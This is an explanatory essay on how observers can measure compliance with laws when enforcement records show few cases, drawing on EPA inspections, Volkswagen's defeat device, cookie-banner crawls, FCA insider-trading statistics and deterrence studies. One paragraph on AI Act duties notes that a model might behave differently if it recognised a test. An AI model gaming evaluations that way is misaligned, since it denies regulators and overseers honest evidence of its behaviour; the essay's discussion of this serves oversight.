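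The clearest evidence of whether a regulator could act comes when it gains staff or powers and the number of cases changes. Schleswig-Holstein's webcam cases had begun before the GDPR applied. Hansen said that the legal assessment was the same before and after, but the old law had not let her office ban the streams. The office banned them within three months of gaining that power, so the missing power had been the limit. The Irish evidence is less clear. The DPC got its full team of three commissioners in September 2025 and issued its next major fine a year later, but that case had been open since 2020 and might have finished anyway. New staff also need training, so a flat number of cases in the first year or two after a budget increase is weak evidence either way. If the number then stays flat for years, the regulator may be spending the money elsewhere or may not want to act.

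A regulator that has plenty of staff but chooses not to act can pass all of these tests. It closes complaints quickly, so it has no backlog and its cases are short. An observer who sees no fines and has ruled out a capacity limit might wrongly conclude that companies comply. Observers can detect such a regulator by looking at cases that need little work, such as unanswered requests for data, cookie banners that outsiders can check themselves, or files that another regulator has already prepared. If it doesn't act on those either, lack of capacity is a poor explanation.

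The new procedural rules provide an unusually good test of whether the old procedure caused the delays, because they cover only cross-border cases, and purely domestic cases at the same regulators can serve as a comparison group. If it did, cross-border cases lodged after 2 April 2027 should be resolved faster while domestic cases take as long as before. If both speed up, something else has changed, such as staffing. The first draft decisions under the 15-month limit may not be due until September 2028, or September 2029 where the lead authority takes the full extension.

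## Measuring compliance without enforcement data

Every check so far relies on information from the regulator, such as its powers, complaint line, files or caseload. That information can look reassuring even when many firms break the law. The most direct test of compliance is to measure the violation rate without using the regulator's cases. An investigator can inspect firms at random, measure what a product physically does, examine what firms show the public, or look for traces that violations leave in other data.

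Inspecting a random sample of firms can settle questions that an empty enforcement record cannot. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 firms, a record of zero enforcement actions was about equally likely whether one firm or 200 broke the law. An inspector who checked 60 of those firms at random and noticed every violation would have a 94% chance of finding none if one firm broke the law, and less than a one in 600,000 chance if 200 did.

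### How much a clean sample proves

The arithmetic behind an empty enforcement record also applies to inspections. If a share p of firms breaks the law, n random inspections should find about n × p violators, and the chance of finding none is about 5% when n × p is 3. If the inspections find no violators, the violation rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. That upper limit is about 5% after 60 clean inspections and 1% after 300.

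Inspectors also miss violations, and if they catch only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × s). The last column below uses s = 6%, the share of potential problems that New York's staff found in employers' published bias audits.

| Random inspections, all clean | Inspector catches every violation | Catches half | Catches 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 17% |
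| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 5% |

Sixty inspections that find no violations provide almost no evidence of compliance if the inspectors miss most violations. Regulators can estimate s, the probability that an inspector detects an existing violation, through a second review like the one in New York or by including a few firms with known violations without telling the inspectors.

The rule of three is too cautious when the sample covers much of the population. If there are only 100 firms and a sample of 60 contains no violators, there are probably no more than three among the other 40. The rule applies only to samples with no violations. If three of 60 sampled firms break the law, the best estimate of the violation rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%.

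Regulators usually inspect firms they already suspect, so the violation rate among inspected firms may not hold for the rest. Cynthia Giles's *Next Generation Compliance* (2022) gives the example of a state that inspects 100 of its 1,000 regulated plants and finds 25 violators. The statewide violation rate isn't necessarily 25%, because nobody inspected the other 900 plants. Giles puts the possible range at 5% to 90%. Strictly, it runs from 2.5%, if all the other plants comply, to 92.5%, if none do.

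If the state had found no violators among the 100 plants, that would show the others were even cleaner only if the state knew which plants to suspect. The 32 companies reviewed in New York, for example, had all published audits, so they were not the most likely violators.

A random sample also needs a list to draw from. In 2007 the Office of Inspector General at the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that the agency could not calculate compliance rates because it had limited knowledge of the regulated population, limited resources and difficulty collecting data from the states. Where no list of regulated firms exists, inspectors can draw from a wider list and ask each firm whether the law applies to it, but this is expensive. If one employer in ten uses a covered hiring tool, inspectors must visit about 600 employers to examine 60 that the law covers.

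### Random inspections by the EPA

The EPA tried random inspections in the early 2000s. It had worked with a statistician to develop a method that combined random inspections with the targeted ones it was already doing. In 2006 the EPA reported these results, counting any facility with at least one violation of the rules examined:

| Group | Rules examined | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemical makers that produce small quantities of hazardous waste | Handling of hazardous waste | 34.3% |
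| Ethylene oxide facilities | Toxic air pollution | 49.2% |
| Cities whose sewers carry both sewage and rainwater | Controls on sewer overflows | 61.4% |

The margin of error was 8.1 percentage points for the first group and 5 for the others. These rates would mean the same thing if the EPA had never fined any of the facilities, but they count a minor lapse the same as a dangerous leak, so they cannot show how much harm the violations did.

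The compliance rates also cover only three small parts of environmental law. The EPA mostly chose groups small enough to need only a modest number of inspections, and it admitted that the rates therefore tended to concern less important matters. The sewer project was the exception. It used more than 200 random inspections that could otherwise have gone to suspected violators, and the agency paid states $150,000 to carry out some of them. In a separate project on foundries, laboratory sampling alone cost $86,000.

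The EPA found no state that used random inspections to calculate a compliance rate. State officials did not want to give up targeted inspections, and one asked, "should inspections be used to measure compliance or to achieve compliance?" Many states instead divided the number of violators by the number of firms inspected, which the EPA called a "hit rate". This rate depends on how well inspectors pick their targets, so it rises as they get better at it, even if no firm has changed its behaviour.

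Malcolm Sparrow told the EPA that calculating a single compliance rate for all its programmes would be futile. A compliance rate has to be defined for a specific rule and a specific group of firms.

### Rates from companies' own reports

Inspections cannot reach most firms. ECOS (2022), the association of US state environmental agencies, reports that inspectors visit fewer than 10% of the roughly 400,000 facilities with federal water-pollution permits in a typical year. But many of these facilities must measure their discharges and report them regularly, including any violations. If nearly all of them report, regulators can measure compliance without drawing a sample. The EPA treats a compliance rate as statistically valid when the data cover at least 80% of the population, which it calls a "near census".

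About 7,000 large facilities report under these permits. According to Giles, between 72% and 75% of them reported at least one violation in each year from 2013 to 2021, and 20% to 25% had serious ones. These figures are probably a minimum, like the health care providers' admissions about the privacy rules.

Giles, who headed the EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, argues that serious violations are far more common than officials assume. She puts the rate at 25% or more of firms for most rules with data, and at 50% to 70% for many rules that cover large facilities. Her book proposes a remedy, so she has an interest in the argument, but the water data come from violations that companies reported themselves.

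Some of her other evidence is less useful here. For example, she infers that at least 70% of the 25 largest coal-power companies seriously violated one air-pollution requirement, because the EPA or an environmental group had sued 18 of them. A lawsuit only alleges a violation. A count of lawsuits would also be zero wherever nobody sued, so it cannot test whether a lack of enforcement means compliance.

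Her main conclusion is that a rule's design matters more to compliance than the industry it covers. Coal plants complied poorly with the requirement in those lawsuits, but had more than 99% compliance under the Acid Rain Program, a separate scheme that limits their emissions and collects data on nearly all of them. A good record under one law is therefore weak evidence that the same firms comply with another.

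The measured violation rate also depends on how a violation is defined. About 28% of inspected sites with underground fuel and chemical tanks had significant violations by the traditional measure, and about 50% did by a newer, more complete one.

Summaries can hide violations even when the underlying reports are honest. In 2008, the serious violation rate among smaller water polluters was 60% in states that gave the EPA data on each facility, while states that sent only summary figures claimed 18%. Giles says the EPA rejected the idea that the states sending summaries had better compliance. A regulator that publishes only a total may likewise make compliance look better than it is.

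The EPA also checked some of the reports through random inspections. The discrepancy rate was 6.25% in iron and steel but 44.2% in metal services, such as plating and finishing. A discrepancy may be an arithmetic error or a concealed discharge, so these rates measure how often reports were wrong, not how much pollution went unreported. Still, an observer who trusted self-reports equally in both industries would have been badly misled about metal services.

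### Volkswagen and the test it could recognise

Official tests can fail in a similar way if a company knows when and how the regulator will run them. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show in a laboratory test that the car emits less than a set amount of pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test year after year.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the work and published the results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which made it harder to attribute the high readings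 to the equipment or to diesel engines in general.

Regulators in California and at the EPA then questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014. California's tests showed that the repair had not solved the problem. In September 2015 the company admitted to using a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It switched the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. The EPA's formal notice that month covered about 482,000 cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

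Before that notice, these cars had passed a long list of tests and there had been no enforcement actions over them. The case shows why it is useful to measure compliance in ways that the company doesn't expect and cannot easily recognise.

A test of three cars cannot show how many manufacturers cheat. It worked well in the Volkswagen case because cars of the same model run the same software, so measuring one car reveals a lot about thousands of others. The road results also did not prove a violation by themselves, because the limit applied to the laboratory test. Regulators still had to find out why the road and laboratory results differed, which took more than a year.

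### Checking cookie banners from outside

Some violations are visible to anyone with a web browser. Under EU law, most websites that track visitors with cookies, small files stored on a visitor's device, must first ask for consent and make refusing as easy as agreeing. Researchers can write a program that visits thousands of sites and records the choices each consent banner offers.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, measured compliance without enforcement data by scanning the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK in September 2019. Their program looked for consent banners from the five most common suppliers of ready-made consent software and successfully read 680 of them. They had first tested the program by hand on 40 sites for each supplier.

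The study checked sites against three minimum conditions. Visitors had to agree by a clear action, such as clicking a button, rather than by continuing to browse. Rejecting all tracking had to take no more clicks than accepting it. No optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, met all three. About a third treated something like scrolling or simply visiting as consent, half had no "reject all" button, and 56% ticked optional boxes in advance.

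The 600 sites whose banners failed outnumber all 311 GDPR fines one researcher found across Europe up to March 2020. The lack of fines for such banners clearly did not mean that websites complied. Failure to detect the violations is also a poor explanation, since the regulator could have looked at the same pages. The remaining explanations are limited capacity, a choice not to act, informal resolution and unfinished cases.

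Nouwens and colleagues call 11.8% a maximum because a banner can meet the three conditions and still break the law in ways their program could not assess, such as giving vague information. A click on "reject" may also have no effect, and they cite a finding that 7.7% of consent systems ignored the user's choice. But the sample leaves out sites that built their own banners and sites with none. A site with no banner may be tracking people illegally or not tracking them at all, so its status is as unclear as that of a New York employer with no published audit.

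Two newer studies cover many more countries:

| | Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | Dimova and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 254,148 in 31 countries | 11,364 in 30 countries |
| Period | August to September 2024 | September 2018 to September 2024 |
| Source | Live websites | Archived copies |
| Banners with a reject option | 45% | 31% in 2024, up from 3% in 2018 |
| Banners meeting all the study's minimum conditions | 15% | Not measured |

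Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, found a banner on 67% of the sites. Their 15% compliance rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11.8%, because they also required the accept and reject buttons to be about equally prominent. The rate ranged from 28% in Spain to 3% in Slovenia. They checked their program by hand against 3,100 screenshots and found it highly accurate at spotting banners and buttons.

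*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) uses web archives to follow the same sites over time. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the number with a reject option rose from 73 to 760. However, a hand check of 500 sites showed that the program used to detect banners found only 53.2% of them. The trend is more reliable than the count in any one year, provided that the program missed similar kinds of banner each year.

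Although both studies cover September 2024, they report different rates for the reject option. Nouwens and colleagues found 45% counting only the first screen of a banner, while Dimova and colleagues found 31% counting a reject option anywhere, which would be expected to give the higher rate. One possible cause is that Nouwens and colleagues counted buttons such as "accept only necessary cookies" as a way to reject. These made up 27% of the reject options they found, and without them their rate would fall to about 33%. Readers should check how each study defined compliance before comparing such rates.

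The studies also disagree about whether regulators made a difference. In their 2026 study, Dimova and colleagues found that countries with more cookie cases had more banners with a reject option (a correlation of 0.42), and that the correlation with published guidance was stronger (0.62). Nouwens and colleagues found little evidence that guidance or fines mattered, but found that the choice of banner supplier explained 18% of the variation in compliance. The correlations in the 2026 study come from only 23 countries, and one of its authors works for the French regulator, whose decisions feature prominently in it. Regulators may also be more active in countries where websites already took privacy more seriously. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases or guidance in the 2026 study, yet 43% of its banners had a reject option.

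Repeated crawls can also detect corrections that never appear in enforcement records. In a 2021 campaign, noyb wrote to 500 websites before filing formal complaints, and 42% of them had fixed problems by August. Those sites used banners from OneTrust, and in the archived pages the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Other banners improved in the same period, so the rise cannot be attributed to the campaign alone.

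### Share prices before a takeover

Insider dealing, or trading on confidential information, happens in private, so researchers can't detect it by crawling websites. But it can affect share prices. A company's shares usually rise when someone announces a bid to buy it, so people who know about the bid in advance can profit by buying early. Their purchases may push the price up before the news is public.

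The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) calculates a "market cleanliness" statistic, the share of takeover announcements that follow a significant abnormal rise in the target's share price. According to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*, the figure for 2025 was 41.1%, and the five-year average was 33.74%. In the first year of its current strategy, the FCA secured prison sentences totalling 11 years in two insider-dealing cases.

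The 41% figure can overstate or understate how often insiders traded before takeovers. The FCA warns that analysts or journalists may have correctly guessed which company would be a target. A statistical test will also flag some ordinary price movements by chance, so the figure would be above zero even in a market with no insider dealing. The statistic can miss insider dealing because it covers only the two days before an announcement and some illegal trades are too small to move the price.

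Comparisons over time are also difficult. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* gives figures of 10% for 2018, 18% for 2019, 22% for 2020, 8% for 2021 and 25% for 2022. In November 2024 the FCA adopted a new method that gives systematically higher results. The 2025 figure of 41.1% is about five times the 2021 figure, but an unknown part of that increase comes from the change in method.

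Only years measured in the same way can be safely compared, such as 2024 (37.8%) and 2025 (41.1%). Even the difference between them may be due to chance, since the FCA says the number of takeovers in its sample has fallen over the past decade. With 50 takeovers in a year, for example, chance alone could move a figure of 41% by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

The FCA therefore publishes two other measures. In 2025 it found abnormal increases in trading volume before 154 of 1,898 announcements that might affect prices, or 8.1%. For the other measure, it looks for traders who made large and unusually profitable trades in a share they did not normally trade, just before important news. It treats 5.5% of the trading it reviewed as potentially anomalous, but it reviewed only 0.5% of all trading. Both figures rose from the previous year, according to the FCA's performance measures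 page, *OE-M08*. Three measures rising together are better evidence than one, but market volatility could raise more than one of them, and the FCA says it may have affected the volume measure.

These statistics can't identify individual offenders, but they can show that a low number of convictions is not good evidence that a market is compliant. A large change in all of them could also help the regulator decide where to look.

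### Which AI duties outsiders can check

Some duties under AI laws leave public evidence, just as cookie rules produce visible banners, while others leave evidence only inside the company. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of how developers discuss the EU's AI Act on the platform Hugging Face, lists four main documents that developers of general-purpose models must prepare: technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Free open-source models without "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models, need only the last two, so an outsider who finds no technical documentation for such a model has not found a violation.

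The training-data summary is the easiest requirement to check. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) notes that companies are expected to meet most of the Act's requirements for general-purpose AI models through internal and confidential documents, and proposes a way to judge the summaries' quality. A summary can be too vague to help an author find out whether a company used their books. It can also be detailed but false, which a reader could not tell without seeing the data.

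| Duty | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data (AI Act) | Whether it exists and how detailed it is | Whether it is accurate |
| Respect websites that opt out of data mining (AI Act) | Whether a company's known crawlers still visit a site that has opted out | Data obtained through other firms or disguised crawlers |
| Tell people they are talking to a chatbot (AI Act) | Whether a notice appears in a test conversation | Systems the tester doesn't know exist |
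| Publish a safety framework (California's SB 53) | Whether it exists and how its text changes | Whether staff follow it |
| Assess and reduce serious risks (AI Act) | Published reports and incidents that become public | Test results, internal decisions and unreported incidents |

Random inspection works particularly well for chatbot notices. A tester could draw 300 customer-service chatbots from a list of company websites, start a conversation with each and record whether it discloses that it is an AI. If all 300 do, the rule of three puts the violation rate for chatbots on that list below about 1%. The Act doesn't require a notice where it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, so the tester would need a legal standard for what counts as obvious.

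Published documents need repeated checks because companies can change them without saying so. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures such undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks. Researchers can do this only if someone saved the earlier versions, and these were missing for some of New York's bias audits. Saving a dated copy of every framework when a law takes effect requires little effort and cannot be done later.

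Testing a model from outside can reveal harmful behaviour, but it has the same weakness as the emissions test. A developer could prepare a model for the expected tests, and the model might behave differently if it recognised a test. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that regulators now ask for. A clean test result should therefore count for less than a clean factory inspection, where the inspector can look behind the machines.

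Checking internal tests and risk management requires access to a company's records and staff, which for the most part only a regulator with legal powers can demand. Because there are few developers of general-purpose models, the regulator could still produce a rate that is informative about compliance. If there were 40 developers, examining the records of 32 would meet the EPA's 80% threshold for a near census. The regulator could then publish the number of violations without naming the companies, even if it fined none of them.

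## Telling deterrence from compliance for other reasons

Random inspections or outside measurements may show that nearly all firms comply, but not whether fear of penalties is the reason. Evidence on that has to come from situations in which the threat of penalties changes or is stronger for some firms than for others.

### The Harrington paradox

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described a puzzle in US environmental enforcement. Regulators rarely inspected most polluters and rarely fined the violators they found, yet polluters were "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time". Under the standard model of deterrence, in which polluters weigh the expected penalty against the gain from violating, many of them would have broken the rules. Economists later called this the Harrington paradox.

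Polluters may have had other reasons to comply. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, list several. Some firms want a green reputation, some people dislike breaking the law, and some firms hope their good performance will lead the regulator to tighten the standard for everyone, which would raise their rivals' costs.

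Harrington showed that the threat of penalties could also explain the pattern. In his model, the regulator rarely inspects firms in an ordinary group and fines violators there lightly. It often inspects firms in a watch group and fines violators there heavily. A firm caught violating in the ordinary group moves to the watch group. A firm found complying in the watch group may return to the ordinary group, while one caught violating there pays the heavy fine and stays. A firm therefore has to consider both the fine and the prospect of years under closer watch.

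### A worked example

The numbers below come from Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment, with each round treated as a year.

| | Ordinary group | Watch group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in a year | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | $50 | $300 |
| Expected fine for violating | $10 | $150 |
| Cost of complying | $200 | $200 |
| After an inspection | Violators move to the watch group | Compliant firms have a 90% chance of returning |

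A firm that thought only about the current year would violate in both groups, since $200 is more than either expected fine. Now suppose the firm also cares about later years, and counts a cost next year as 90% of the same cost today. Let A be its total expected cost from now on if it starts in the ordinary group, and W the same total if it starts in the watch group. If it violates in the ordinary group and complies in the watch group, then

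A = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8A + 0.2W)

W = 200 + 0.9 × (0.55W + 0.45A)

The 0.45 is the chance that an inspector visits (50%) multiplied by the chance that the regulator then lets the firm return (90%). Solving the equations gives A = $599 and W = $877. The same method gives the cost of the other strategies:

| Strategy | Total cost, starting in the ordinary group | Total cost, starting in the watch group |
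|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Never comply | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Violate in the ordinary group, comply in the watch group | $599 | $877 |

The last strategy is the cheapest from either starting point. In the watch group, complying costs $50 more this year than violating, but it gives the firm a 45% chance of moving to a group where its future costs are $277 lower. That chance is worth about $112 today, so the firm complies even though the expected fine is below the cost of compliance. Economists call this effect leverage. With these numbers, a firm in the watch group would comply at any cost up to about $350, more than twice the expected fine.

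How often a firm complies depends on its chance of returning to the ordinary group as well as on the fines. With the same fines and inspections, a firm would never comply if the regulator let only 10% of compliant firms return. With a 25% chance, the firm finds compliance worthwhile and complies in about 62% of years. With a 90% chance, it complies in about 31% of years, because it soon returns to the ordinary group and starts violating again.

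In the model, the enforcement record can also show zero fines whether or not firms comply. Suppose the regulator replaces the $50 fine with a warning letter and changes nothing else. Firms still move to the watch group after a violation and still comply there, so nobody ever pays a fine. Yet the $300 fine is the only reason any firm complies. If firms came to think that the regulator would impose it less than about 55% of the time, they would stop complying. If the regulator in fact never imposed it, the record would still show zero fines.

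Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who earned between $6.75 and $15.25 depending on their choices. With the numbers above, the model predicts no compliance in the ordinary group and full compliance in the watch group. The actual rates were 11% and 63%. Students also violated more when compliance cost more and when the chance of returning to the ordinary group was lower. They responded to the leverage, though less sharply than the model predicts, and students playing for a few dollars may not behave like a paper mill's managers.

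Outsiders can check whether a regulator works this way by seeing whether it inspects past violators more often. Shimshack and Ward (2019) list six US agencies, including those for workplace safety, medicines and securities, that treat frequent violators more harshly as standard practice. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of US paper mills in which regulators inspected a mill more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. But a regulator without such a pattern may still have leverage. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a regulator could save inspections by moving firms into the watch group at random and releasing them only when an inspection showed that they complied.

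Leverage may be strongest when a law is new. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe a theory in which the regulator treats some firms cooperatively, and firms initially invest more in compliance than the expected penalty justifies to earn that treatment. This early compliance would depend on firms believing that the regulator keeps track of who behaved well.

Another explanation is that regulators trade leniency for compliance. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest that the US Environmental Protection Agency may tolerate violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. For example, it might overlook a late report from a company that repairs a faulty filter. If so, punishing the violations it tolerates could reduce compliance overall.

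### What Norwegian inspectors found

All these explanations assume that most firms complied, which the economists Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle doubted. Harrington had written that polluters were "thought" to comply, and some of the later papers that treat this as a fact rely on his paper or its sources. One survey they cite contains no evidence of its own and refers back to Harrington. Two other US studies reported violation rates often far above 50%. Establishing a real paradox would also require evidence that complying costs more than the expected penalty, and reliable figures on firms' costs are hard to get.

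Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, examined Norwegian records from 1992 to 2002, which at first sight showed the same paradox. Firms that had to file yearly pollution reports were inspected only about once every 27 months, and inspectors considered prosecution after only about 3% of inspections. Yet severe violations that persisted from one inspection to the next were rare.

From 1997 to 2002, inspectors found at least one violation in 79% of inspections, and 93% of inspected firms had at least one over those years. Most violations were minor, such as gaps in a firm's internal routines, but inspectors recorded major violations in 12% of inspections.

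Norway also treated minor and major violations very differently. The pollution authority normally began with a warning letter and took no further action if the firm documented by the deadline that it had corrected the problem. Firms that ignored the letter risked administrative fines, the loss of their permit or prosecution. Almost every firm that the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. Several paid hundreds of thousands of euros, and the maximum prison sentence was 15 years. Firms also had to pay for their own inspections, at up to about €25,000 each. Those that had performed badly were inspected again about 241 days sooner than other firms in the same risk class, which roughly halved the wait for the riskiest firms.

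The average inspection rate, one visit every 27 months, was misleading too. Visits that infrequent will rarely catch someone pouring chemicals into a river for five minutes, but Norwegian inspectors mainly checked equipment, maintenance and routines, sometimes for several days, and a manager can't easily hide years of neglect from such a visit.

Firms therefore broke the rules that carried little threat and mostly avoided the serious, lasting violations that carried a severe threat, as the standard model predicts. The published version, *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006), more cautiously calls the pattern "less paradoxical". The data come from one country and do not prove that the threat caused the pattern. Firms may also avoid severe pollution because it alarms neighbours, harms workers or damages their reputation. The records also do not show what the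 same firms would have done without the threat of prosecution.

Resources' *Improving Clean Water Act Enforcement* notes that compliance with US water pollution rules is high by some measures and low by others. Before asking why firms comply, an observer should therefore find out which rules they comply with and how serious the remaining violations are.

### What changed after the first insider-trading prosecution

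The most useful evidence of deterrence comes from moments when the threat of enforcement changes, such as a first prosecution, which shows that the authorities are willing to use the law.

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, studied the 103 countries that had stock markets at the end of 1998. Insider trading was illegal in 87 of them, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. The other 49 had brought no cases, some of them for decades. Malaysia passed its law in 1973 and brought its first case in 1996. The Economist reported the study in *The cost of inequity* (2000) and wrote that a lack of prosecutions probably means lax enforcement rather than a lack of insider trading.

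The researchers could not count illegal trades, so they looked at the cost of equity, the return that shareholders require for holding shares in a country. If a share is expected to pay €10 a year forever, investors who require a 10% return will pay €100 for it, and investors who require 8% will pay €125. The company therefore raises more money from the same share when investors require a lower return. Investors who fear that insiders will trade against them require a higher return to compensate, so less insider trading should lower the cost of equity.

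Nobody can observe the return that investors require. Bhattacharya and Daouk estimated it from the stock market's actual average monthly return, adjusted for risk, a method The Economist called crude but widely used. This measure can rise for a while when the required return falls. In the example, a fall in the required return from 10% to 8% immediately raises the share price by 25%, which first appears in the data as an unusually high return.

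The cost of equity did not change after a country passed an insider-trading law, once the researchers controlled for other differences between markets, such as how easily investors could buy and sell shares. It fell significantly after the first prosecution, by an average of 5% according to The Economist.

"The World Price of Insider Trading" reports that countries' cost of equity did not change when they introduced insider trading laws, but fell after the first prosecution. This suggests that investors ignored the law until someone enforced it, but it is only indirect evidence about violations. The cost of equity reflects what investors believe, and they may have felt safer even if insiders traded as before. Insiders may also have traded less for reasons other than fear of prosecution. The cost of equity could also have fallen for a separate reason. A government that is improving its courts,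 for example, is more likely both to bring a first case and to attract investors, whatever insiders do.

Of the 38 countries, 29 brought their first case after 1989, so other changes in world markets during the 1990s could have contributed to the fall in the cost of equity. Bhattacharya and Daouk, in *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* (2009), adjusted for each calendar year and found the same results. They also found that a lower cost of equity tended to come before a first prosecution, so part of the apparent effect could run the other way. They therefore estimated the cost of equity, the passing of a law and its enforcement together, taking corruption, law and order and the quality of the bureaucracy into account. The fall after enforcement remained, but such a model can adjust only for measured changes.

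The 2009 paper also separated laws without a prosecution from laws with one, which the earlier tests had not done. In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country banned insider trading and did not enforce the ban. In developed countries, it did not change significantly. The researchers' explanation depends on some people obeying the law without any threat. Suppose ten insiders trade on vague hints. Competition keeps their profits too small for any of them to pay for precise information. After an unenforced ban, eight law-abiding insiders stop. The remaining two face less competition, so precise information becomes worth buying, and ordinary investors lose more than before.

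This explanation applies only to laws against conduct that also protects people from others who do the same, as carrying a gun might. Bhattacharya and Daouk say that it doesn't apply to pollution, because polluting doesn't protect a factory from other factories' smoke. Their evidence is also mixed. The results held when they replaced the division into emerging and developed markets with measures of corruption or of controls on foreign capital, but not when they used the share of foreign investors, the protection of minority shareholders or a survey measure of trust.

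Research closer to the trades themselves does not settle the matter. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2023) used records of 530 investigations by the US securities regulator and two events that raised expected penalties. It found that when legal risk rose, insiders traded less aggressively and concentrated on their most valuable tips. This is good evidence that penalties affect people who trade illegally, but the investigation records don't cover people who gave up insider trading altogether. Another study, which Bhattacharya and Daouk cite, found that harsher laws deterred insider trading but enforcement increased its frequency and profitability.

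In *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, Fernandes and Ferreira (2009) studied the first enforcement of insider trading laws in 48 countries. They found that share prices came to reflect more information about individual companies, mainly in developed markets. In emerging markets, they argue, insiders' information largely stopped reaching prices, while some private information became public and lowered the cost of equity. A fall in the cost of equity can therefore result from better disclosure as well as from less illegal trading.

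### When the regulator fines a neighbour

Pollution data allow a more direct test, because US paper mills report their own violations every month whether or not anyone acts on them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed the reported discharges of two common water pollutants from 217 large mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. The authorities carried out 2,132 inspections and imposed 24 fines for 423 violations, or about one for every 18. The average fine was $48,000.

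In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Nearly all of this effect came from the regulator's reputation. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined one, and the extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from chance. The reputation effect reduced the probability of a violation by 64% in the first year and 27% in the second. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, even though the agencies issued more of them than fines.

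Whether a fine was issued mattered more than its size. A 10% larger fine reduced the probability of a violation by only about a further 1%. This is consistent with mills using fines to judge whether the regulator is serious, although it may also reflect bad publicity or strained relations with the agency.

Two details weaken the objection that regulators tend to act after an unusually bad period, which would have ended anyway. Fines came more than five months after a violation on average, whereas spells of unusually frequent violations faded within about three months. The researchers also compared each mill with its own past and adjusted for prices, production and the state's general record.

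A more serious objection is that mills that had just seen a neighbour pay a fine might have hidden violations in their self-reports rather than prevented them. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this. After a fine, mills reported about the same compliance in months when an inspector was present as in other months. But inspectors had to talk to the plant's managers before a visit, so a dishonest mill could have cleaned up before the inspector arrived.

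These results show how much a fine adds to compliance, not how much compliance depends on the threat of enforcement as a whole. In an average month, just over 2% of the mills had a violation. Cutting violations by two-thirds would raise compliance from about 98% to a little over 99%, so most compliance did not depend on a recent fine in the same state. Mills may have complied for other reasons, because of older cases, or because they knew agencies could impose fines. Fifteen of the 23 authorities imposed no fines for these pollutants in all nine years.

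A single jurisdiction rarely has enough data for such a test. If it has ten mills, each with a 2% chance of a violation in any month, it will average about 2.4 violations a year. A fine that cuts the rate by 64% would lower that average to about 0.9. But even if the rate did not change, about 31% of years would have one violation or none. Shimshack and Ward could detect the effect because they had more than 200 mills and several years of monthly data.

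### Signs that the threat is working

Together these studies suggest signs that an observer can look for under other laws. Each has an innocent explanation that needs checking.

| Sign of deterrence | Example | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance jumps at the first case | Cost of equity after a first prosecution | A wider reform, or firms learning what the rule requires |
| Compliance differs with the chance of inspection | Students in the ordinary and watch groups | Inspectors' advice, or the regulator's choice of whom to inspect |
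| Compliance fades when no new case comes | Paper mills two years after a fine | Staff turnover, rising costs or new firms |
| Compliance stops at the law's border | The employer that avoided hiring tools only for New York jobs | Respect for the law, whatever the penalty |

A jump in compliance after a fine is convincing evidence of deterrence only when compared with the change among firms that the fine could not have frightened. Suppose the violation rate falls from 10% to 4% in a country that has just fined its first company, and from 10% to 8% in neighbouring countries with the same law and no fines. Two of the six percentage points would probably have disappeared anyway, so at most four are likely to be due to the fine. Even those four may not be due to fear. Many of the health organisations that KPMG audited had not known about the requirements they broke, and such firms can learn the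 rule from news of a fine. Firms that already knew the rule are a better test, since they learn little from a fine except that the regulator may act.

The effect of inspections is easiest to interpret when firms are chosen at random. Otherwise, inspectors mostly visit firms they suspect of violations, and those firms will look worse than the rest even if inspection improves them. Firms may also improve only what inspectors look at. In an extreme case, Volkswagen used software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. Telle warns in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* that Norwegian inspectors' focus on internal routines could reduce violations while emissions stayed the same or even rose.

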